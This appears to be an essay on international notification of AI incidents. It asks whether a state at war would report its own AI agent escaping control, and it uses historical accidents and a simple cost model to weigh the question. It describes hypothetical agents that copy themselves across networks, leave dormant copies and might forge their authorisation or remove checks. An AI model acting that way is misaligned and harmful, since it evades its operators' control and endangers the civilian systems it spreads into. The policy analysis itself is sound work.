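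The three approaches therefore fit together fairly well. Washington would get the news through Ortega's duty, officials would use a threshold to decide when to pass it on, and a rehearsed plan would give them something definite to ask for. The threshold is the weakest point, because the two governments would have to agree on it and each would fear having to report more often than the other. All three approaches also assume that the agent belongs to a company.

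### Would a disaster produce a treaty?

Some writers expect governments to agree on stronger rules only after something terrible has happened. Analysts at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, have suggested that an AI disaster could lead to a treaty, as Chernobyl did. Earlier cases support this view. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and by January 1914 thirteen countries had signed a convention on safety at sea. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

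But people who look for the origins of treaties will find disasters, and may overlook the disasters that led to little or nothing. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in December 1984. A worldwide treaty on major industrial accidents took until 1993, and only about twenty states have ratified it. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no treaty on notification, although the United States proposed one. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed stricter wording for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but a conference in 2015 settled for a non-binding declaration.

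Epidemics are a closer comparison, because a state must report something it would rather hide. The SARS outbreak of 2003, which China at first concealed, led governments to revise the International Health Regulations. Since 2007 states have had to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The nuclear convention sets no such deadline. Yet on 31 December 2019 the organisation's office in China learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, and had to ask the Chinese government about them.

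Covid-19 killed millions of people and was a far greater shock than Chernobyl, but governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. They postponed negotiations on its most disputed part, which covers sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits from them. The United States stayed out of the agreement.

The nearest precedent for an escaped AI agent may be NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread by itself to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. It also stopped automatic radiation monitoring at Chernobyl, so staff had to take measurements by hand. Russia warned nobody and denied responsibility. The United States and Britain publicly blamed it eight months later. The attack was not followed by a treaty on warning other countries about such programs.

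The disasters that quickly led to agreements had clear causes. Nobody could doubt what had happened to the *Titanic* or where the fallout of 1986 came from. In 1986 the responsible government also wanted an agreement, and the new duties cost little. After NotPetya, the responsible government denied responsibility. After Covid-19, negotiators argued about money, patents and access to vaccines, which cost much more than notifying other countries of an accident.

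An AI disaster could lead to either a reporting agreement or retaliation. If a company's agent caused a long power failure in a foreign country and the company admitted it, governments would be under great pressure to act, and a duty to notify would be the easiest measure to agree on. If nobody could prove whose agent it was, or the suspected state denied responsibility, sanctions and retaliation would be more likely. A hidden accident would lead to neither outcome, as was the case with Kyshtym.

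The channel is modest evidence on this point. The incidents of 2026 did little harm, yet within weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, the United States proposed an alert system to China, its main rival. But the two governments had agreed to talk about AI in May, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agents, so the incidents gave existing talks something to agree on.

Waiting for a disaster is also a poor way to get a good agreement. Negotiators drafted the 1986 nuclear notification convention in a hurry and left its reporting threshold vague. Officials in Washington and Beijing could agree now on a threshold for reporting AI incidents, the staff for the channel and the format of messages, before either government has to answer to victims.

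## Would a state at war report a loss of control over AI?

The United States and China are at peace, and both want their trade talks to continue. A state at war would have to send its warning to a government it is trying to defeat. No government is known to have had to decide whether to warn an enemy about an AI system, so the best evidence comes from other accidents and from the companies' 2026 incidents.

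In the table below, the delay runs from the accident to the first official message, or to a public admission if no message is on record.

| Accident | Who detected it, apart from those responsible | Did the report admit the sender's own fault? | Military? | Relations | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | The CIA, in part | Yes, in 1989 | Yes | Cold War rivals | Nearly 32 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A Swedish power station | Not at first | No | Cold War, with Sweden neutral | 68 hours in public, about three days to other governments |
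| K-219, 1986 | Nobody known before the Soviet message | Partly: a fire, but not the missile | Yes | Rivals about to hold a summit | About a day |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA specialists suspected damage | No, a tsunami caused it | No | Mostly friendly | About three hours after the regulator heard |
| NotPetya, 2017 | The companies it hit | No report | Yes | Russia and Ukraine in armed conflict | No admission |
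| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Air filters across Europe | No report | Probably not | Poor, but no war with the countries affected | No admission by August 2025 |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Monitors in a nearby Russian city | Partly: an accident, but not the weapon | Yes | Rivals | Five days to confirm the radiation |
| Stray Indian missile, 2022 | Pakistan's armed forces | Yes | Yes | Hostile but calm | About two days |
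| Fire at Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | Viewers of live video | No, Ukraine blamed Russia | No | At war | Hours |
| First strike at Bushehr, March 2026 | Russian staff at the plant | No, an enemy caused it | No | At war | Hours |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Yes | No | Friendly companies | Nine days, but the same day OpenAI understood |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Nobody | Yes | No | Allies | 84 days |

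Four governments reported within about a day: Japan after the tsunami, Ukraine during the fire at Zaporizhzhia, Iran after the strike at Bushehr, and the Soviet Union when the submarine K-219 caught fire. Japan, Ukraine and Iran had little fault to admit, because a natural disaster or an enemy had caused the damage. All four could expect outsiders to find out soon anyway.

In the most encouraging case, Moscow told its main rival about an accident on K-219, a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, though the coming summit gave it an unusual reason to be candid. OpenAI's two cases fit the same pattern. The company told Hugging Face, which was already investigating, on the day it understood what had happened, but took weeks to report the Medicare breach, which nobody else had noticed.

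The governments that concealed accidents could keep denying them with few consequences. No foreign country needed Soviet help after Kyshtym or Russian help after the ruthenium release, and in both cases the evidence stayed inside the country or faded. NotPetya did enormous damage abroad, but Russia could not have reported its spread without admitting a deliberate attack on Ukraine.

All the accidents in the table that a government hid for years, or still denies, were Soviet or Russian, so some of the pattern may come from one country's habits. The table also leaves out every accident that a government hid successfully. No state at war in the table promptly told its enemy about its own mistake. India came closest with the stray missile, but it took two days to do so, and there was no crisis that week.

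### Why it might report

In the earlier example, an army cyber unit's agent escaped while breaking into the enemy's railway network and got into hospital computers on both sides of the front. The army can have the hospitals on its own side cleaned, but it has no authority over those on the enemy's side, and copies running there can spread back. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may leave dormant copies that start up again once the emergency measures end. He also notes that an AI system that has spread to several countries forces governments either to coordinate or to violate one another's sovereignty.

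Sending the enemy a list of the infected machines would be simpler than having the unit break into the enemy's hospitals again and try to delete the copies itself, since hospital staff can unplug the machines. A state at war may not mind violating its enemy's sovereignty, but the defenders would see a new attack on their hospitals and fight it, and the unit might damage equipment that patients depend on.

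The two governments would not have to trust each other for this to work. In the Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says that an alert system requires only that both sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because it was safer if its rival's weapons were under control. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that Washington may again want to keep competitors safer for the same reason.

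Those two governments were rivals at peace, but even warring armies held their fire around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in October 2025 so that crews could repair its power line. Each side had its own reasons to fear an accident there.

A government would gain most from reporting a loss of control if its AI agent had reached the enemy's nuclear command or missile-warning systems. If it stayed silent, the enemy could mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate, as it could after an accidental missile launch. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations published online, lists misinterpretation and escalation as the main dangers of having no dedicated channel.

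All of this assumes that the copies endanger the state that sent them. If the copies harmed only the enemy's hospitals, a ruthless government would have little practical reason to warn anyone. It would still have legal reasons, because the laws of war protect hospitals and the Corfu Channel judgment treats a duty to warn as a matter of humanity.

### Why it might stay silent

The enemy would learn from an honest report that the army had broken into its railway network, that the army had an agent capable of doing so, and that the army's commanders could not stop that agent. The enemy could then fix the flaw in the railway's defences, search the copies of the agent for other flaws they exploit, and attack while the unit was busy with the clean-up.

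In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call these losses "adaptation costs", meaning that a state suffers when others change their behaviour in response to information it has disclosed. In their example from the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders, alerted by the pictures, had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. According to a draft of the book, the CIA's director concluded in 1963 that publishing the agency's evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba the year before had impaired American intelligence collection, even though it had helped President Kennedy win support.

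Secrecy about military AI begins well before an accident. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that governments have strategic reasons to conceal which models they use in intelligence and security work and what they use them for. The companies that supply those models face contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. An officer who wanted to report an AI's escape might therefore have to reveal a programme that the government has never acknowledged.

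The enemy might also take the report for a trick, since an attacker could send the message "disconnect these forty machines at once" on the eve of an offensive. The recipient's staff could inspect the machines, but finding strange files would confirm only that the sender put them there, not why. An honest warning could therefore strengthen the belief that the incident was an attack. Prosecutors could also use the warning as evidence after the war.

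A government at war can also easily stay silent. Both sides' hackers are already attacking each other's networks, so one more intrusion may attract little attention, and the government can blame it on someone else.

### Why it might report late, or only in part

Military secrets lose their value quickly. Once the enemy has discovered the break-in at the railway, or the offensive it was meant to support is over, the unit has much less to protect. Carnegie and Carson observe that states may be comfortable disclosing old information, and that a state loses little by disclosing a secret that is about to come out anyway. A commander might therefore wait a week to report the accident without intending to hide it for decades.

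Unfortunately, a warning loses its value in the same week, because the agent can copy itself many times before the operation ends, and each copy makes the clean-up harder. A government that waits until reporting would do it little harm will usually report when the warning is least useful to others.

Partial reports are attractive for the same reasons. In its statement about "isotope power sources" at Nyonoksa, Rosatom acknowledged an accident without naming the weapon. The cyber unit could even warn people without making a report, by sending the hospitals an anonymous list of infected machines or asking a neutral government to pass it on. This would prevent much of the harm with little downside, if anyone read and believed the message. Even OpenAI's signed email to Services Australia went unread at first.

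Delayed or partial disclosure was more common in the past cases than either prompt, full disclosure or permanent silence. But an escaped AI agent could be a danger that is still growing at home and that only a foreign government could stop, and few of the governments in the table faced a danger like that.

### A simple model

We can model the choice by comparing the state's expected losses from revealing the accident with those from hiding it. Let *R* be the loss from revealing the accident, *p* the chance that it comes out anyway, *S* the extra penalty for having hidden it, and *H* the harm avoided by warning others.

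A government that reports pays *R* and saves *H*, so reporting costs it *R* − *H*. A government that hides the accident pays nothing if it gets away with it, and *R* + *S* if it doesn't, so on average hiding costs *p*(*R* + *S*). Reporting is the cheaper choice when *R* − *H* is smaller than *p*(*R* + *S*), which is the same as:

*H* + *pS* > (1 − *p*)*R*

Solving for *p* gives the chance of exposure above which reporting pays:

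*p* > (*R* − *H*) / (*R* + *S*)

The numbers in these examples are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | *R* | *S* | *H* | Reporting pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| War | 30 | 2 | 1 | about 0.91 |
| War, with a danger that spreads back | 30 | 2 | 20 | about 0.31 |

War raises *R* because the enemy will use what it learns. It lowers *S* because a government already facing bombs and sanctions has little further punishment to fear for lying. In the second example the government has to be almost certain of exposure before it reports, while in the third a chance of exposure of about one in three is enough. If *H* were larger than *R*, the government should report even if nobody could find out.

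*H* includes only harm that the reporting government cares about. This covers damage to its own hospitals, its allies and neutral countries, as well as the risk of retaliation. Damage to the enemy may not count, or a cynical government may even welcome it.

Harsher penalties do little to encourage reporting in war. If *S* rises from 2 to 10 in the second example, the threshold only falls from 0.91 to about 0.73. Making a report less damaging to the state than exposure helps more. If a confidential channel reduced the damage from a report to 10, while the damage from discovery by others stayed at 30, the threshold would be (10 − 1) / (30 + 2), or about 0.28.

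The formula also explains some of the late reports. *R* falls as the secrets age and *p* rises as investigators get closer, so a government that was right to keep quiet at first, according to the formula, may be right to report a few days later.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is confusion within the government. It assumes that the government knows what has happened and can estimate its chances of exposure, but Soviet leaders spent the first day after Chernobyl believing that the reactor was intact. With AI, the relevant knowledge may be spread across several offices. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and other bodies share oversight of AI companies in China.

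Reporting would also affect people within the same government differently. The cyber unit's commander would bear much of *R*, through a ruined operation and perhaps a court martial, while the health ministry would gain most of *H*. If only the commander knows about the accident, he decides whether to report it based on what he himself would gain or lose, and the ministry has no say.

Disbelief reduces *H*, because a warning that nobody acts on prevents no harm. If the enemy in the third example would act on only one such warning in four, the expected benefit drops from 20 to 5 and the threshold rises from 0.31 to about 0.78, which is nearly as bad as if the danger weren't shared. An enemy that believes the warning may still exploit it, by leaving some copies running to study them or by following their connections back to the unit's other operations. The sender can't know in advance how large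 *R* will become.

The model also starts after the accident, but war may make accidents more common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether conflicts between smaller powers lead to the deployment of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and whether such conflicts make a loss of control more harmful. It finds the connection plausible but less grounded in evidence than the links from these conflicts to great-power escalation and catastrophic terrorism.

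### Messages an enemy can check

A treaty for wartime would have to lower *R* or raise *p*. Carnegie and Carson studied how international organisations lower *R* for intelligence. A state often wants to show that another state has broken the rules, but cannot do so without exposing its spies or satellites. They call this a disclosure dilemma. Their theory is mainly about evidence against others, but they acknowledge that disclosure can harm a state if it incriminates that state, as it would one whose AI agent has escaped. Such a state does have one thing to gain from disclosure, which is clearing its name of having attacked hospitals on purpose, and they also count this as a benefit.

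A state can lower *R* by saying less, as India's expert suggested in 1986 for weapons accidents. But Carnegie and Carson point out that if a message leaves out sensitive details, the recipient may have too little to act on, and it has good reason to suspect manipulation when the sender has a stake in the outcome.

Both problems are smaller for an escaped agent than for most intelligence, because the evidence is on the recipient's own machines. A useful minimal message could list the infected machines, the time of the first intrusion and digital fingerprints of the agent's files. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Search programs can use it to recognise identical copies, but it doesn't contain the file itself. The message could leave out the operation's purpose, the model's design and the flaws it exploited. Hospital staff could then confirm the infection within minutes, though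 they would have only the sender's word that nobody had ordered it. Fingerprints would also miss any copy the agent had altered.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a similarly bare notice for offensive AI operations that might harm civilians. A government would confirm that it had reviewed the operation and judged it proportionate, without disclosing the evidence. The paper concedes a serious weakness, which is that the duty to give notice begins with the government's own finding, so a government can avoid the duty by never making one. It proposes requiring the notice when officials authorise the operation. No army would announce a cyber operation to its enemy in advance, but it could inform a closed committee of its own parliament. Someone outside the unit would then know that the agent existed and could ask what had happened to it, making it harder for a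 commander to conceal from his own government that the agent had escaped.

### Agreed formats and limits on use

Agreeing on a reporting form in advance gives lawyers and generals less to argue over than a report written from scratch, and it makes omissions easier to see. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for the United States and China, would have each side send a summary within 48 hours through existing secure contact points. The summary would cover the nature of the failure, whether the developer had contained it, its impact and the planned follow-up. It would also include a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how it performed in tests.

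The form would need changes for use in a war, since few armies would give the enemy a model card for a cyber weapon. A state should also send the list of machines immediately, without waiting to complete the rest of the form. The proposal sensibly expects that reporting would have to be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, because the two governments trust each other so little.

Non-punitive reporting is the hardest of these to achieve between enemies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that reporting systems work better when they cover risks that everyone wants to reduce, or when they offer safe harbours, which protect those who report from some of the consequences. A domestic regulator can promise not to prosecute a company and keep that promise, but a general who learns that the enemy's cyber unit is in trouble will use the information whatever his government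 has signed, and the state deciding whether to report knows this.

A limit on use is more believable if the sender can see whether the enemy is keeping to it. Two states could agree that a report is not in itself an admission of an unlawful attack, and that neither side will attack the people and machines removing the agent. The sender would soon notice if the enemy broke the second promise. Neither promise would protect secrets, but together they would lower *R* somewhat by removing part of the legal and physical risk.

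### A confidential recipient

Carnegie and Carson compare a well-designed international organisation to a bank vault. A state gives sensitive evidence only to the organisation, whose specialists check it and publish only their conclusion. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked this way. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material, the United States gave it intelligence that helped indict Slobodan Milošević. In the nuclear field, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2017) found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after reforms improved its ability to protect it.

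A vault could let the cyber unit warn the enemy without showing it the evidence. The organisation would pass the list of infected machines to the enemy at once. The organisation's specialists would then examine the agent's instructions and logs in private, and announce whether these supported the claim that the hospitals were never a target. The railway operation would stay secret unless the enemy had already found it. This closely resembles the confidential channel in the model, which reduced the harm to a state from reporting but not the harm from exposure.

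The International Committee of the Red Cross is one candidate for this role, because it already visits prisoners on both sides of wars and confidentially reports its findings to the authorities holding them. It would need many more technical specialists, and both armies would have to accept them. A neutral state with a good cyber agency might be able to start sooner.

Secrecy would never be complete. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He thought the protections were still useful because they kept out almost everyone else. They are less reassuring in a war, when the enemy may be one of the governments with the best hackers. It would be safer to let the specialists read the logs at the sender's site and take nothing away.

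Governments also leak information for their own purposes. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's nuclear work that it said came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) took this as a reason for the IAEA to handle third-party information with great care. But however careful the organisation was, it could not stop the enemy from publishing the warning once the enemy had received it.

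### Raising the chance of exposure

Better detection would make it riskier for a state to stay silent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) looks at how investigators could find signs of a loss of control in open sources, such as transcripts that users post of AI systems ignoring instructions or manipulating people. It also recommends giving oversight bodies access to non-public infrastructure data. Transcripts would be unlikely to reveal a military agent, because the public doesn't talk to it. Data on rented servers might, because the agent in the example had copied itself onto machines in other countries. Neutral governments could examine those machines without asking either army.

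Monitoring by AI companies would not be enough on its own. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that fed propaganda into the training data of AI systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the network. According to the paper, even perfect visibility across all developers would not have revealed it.

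Detection also does not guarantee exposure, so *p* may be lower than it looks. Carnegie and Carson use declassified documents in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* to show that American leaders sometimes concealed other countries' nuclear violations. The leaders did this when they thought they could not reverse a violation and feared that news of it would lead other states to break the rules too. A government that noticed a foreign army's escaped agent might likewise keep quiet to avoid setting off a rush to deploy such agents. It might also want to study the agent undisturbed.

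### Practice before a war

After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. Having a telephone number did not help, because nobody in Beijing was willing to answer. People who have exchanged test messages for years are more likely to pick up and to recognise a genuine message. RAND draws a similar lesson from the permissive action links, where earlier contacts between specialists made later cooperation possible. It also thinks incident reporting is a safer subject for such contacts than technical help, which could make the rival's AI more capable as well as safer.

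*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the two countries agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents together afterwards. Old incidents would be good for practice. The United States could send China a complete notification about the Medicare breach, in the agreed format, and Chinese specialists could reply with the questions they would have needed answered. Both sides would learn which parts of the form were useless without exchanging any secrets.

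Rehearsals mostly address factors that the model omits. They reduce confusion, because officers learn what an escape looks like and whom to call. They also reduce a single commander's control over reporting, because more people know the procedure and expect to see it used. The receiving side can practice checking a message that may be false. But rehearsals can't reproduce the pressure on an officer whose report might lead to deaths on his own side.

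### An old rule about loose mines

The 1907 Hague treaty on naval mines already sets rules for weapons that escape control in wartime. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and it requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. A navy that can no longer watch over a minefield must announce the danger zone to shipowners and, through diplomatic channels, to governments.

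The notice goes to everyone, so a navy does not have to address its enemy or explain what the minefield was for. A treaty on military AI could copy this by sending the list of infected machines to all governments through a neutral office, provided other attackers couldn't use the list to find machines that were easy to enter. It could also copy the one-hour limit by requiring AI agents to stop unless their operators keep renewing their authorisation. That would help even if no state reported a loss of control, although an agent capable of escaping might also learn to forge the authorisation or remove the check.

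The treaty is weak on timing because navies only have to announce the danger "as soon as military exigencies permit". States at war would probably insist on a similar phrase for AI. The drafters could then let the sender delay disclosing the operation, the model and the cause of the accident, but require it to release the addresses of hospitals and other protected civilian systems at once.
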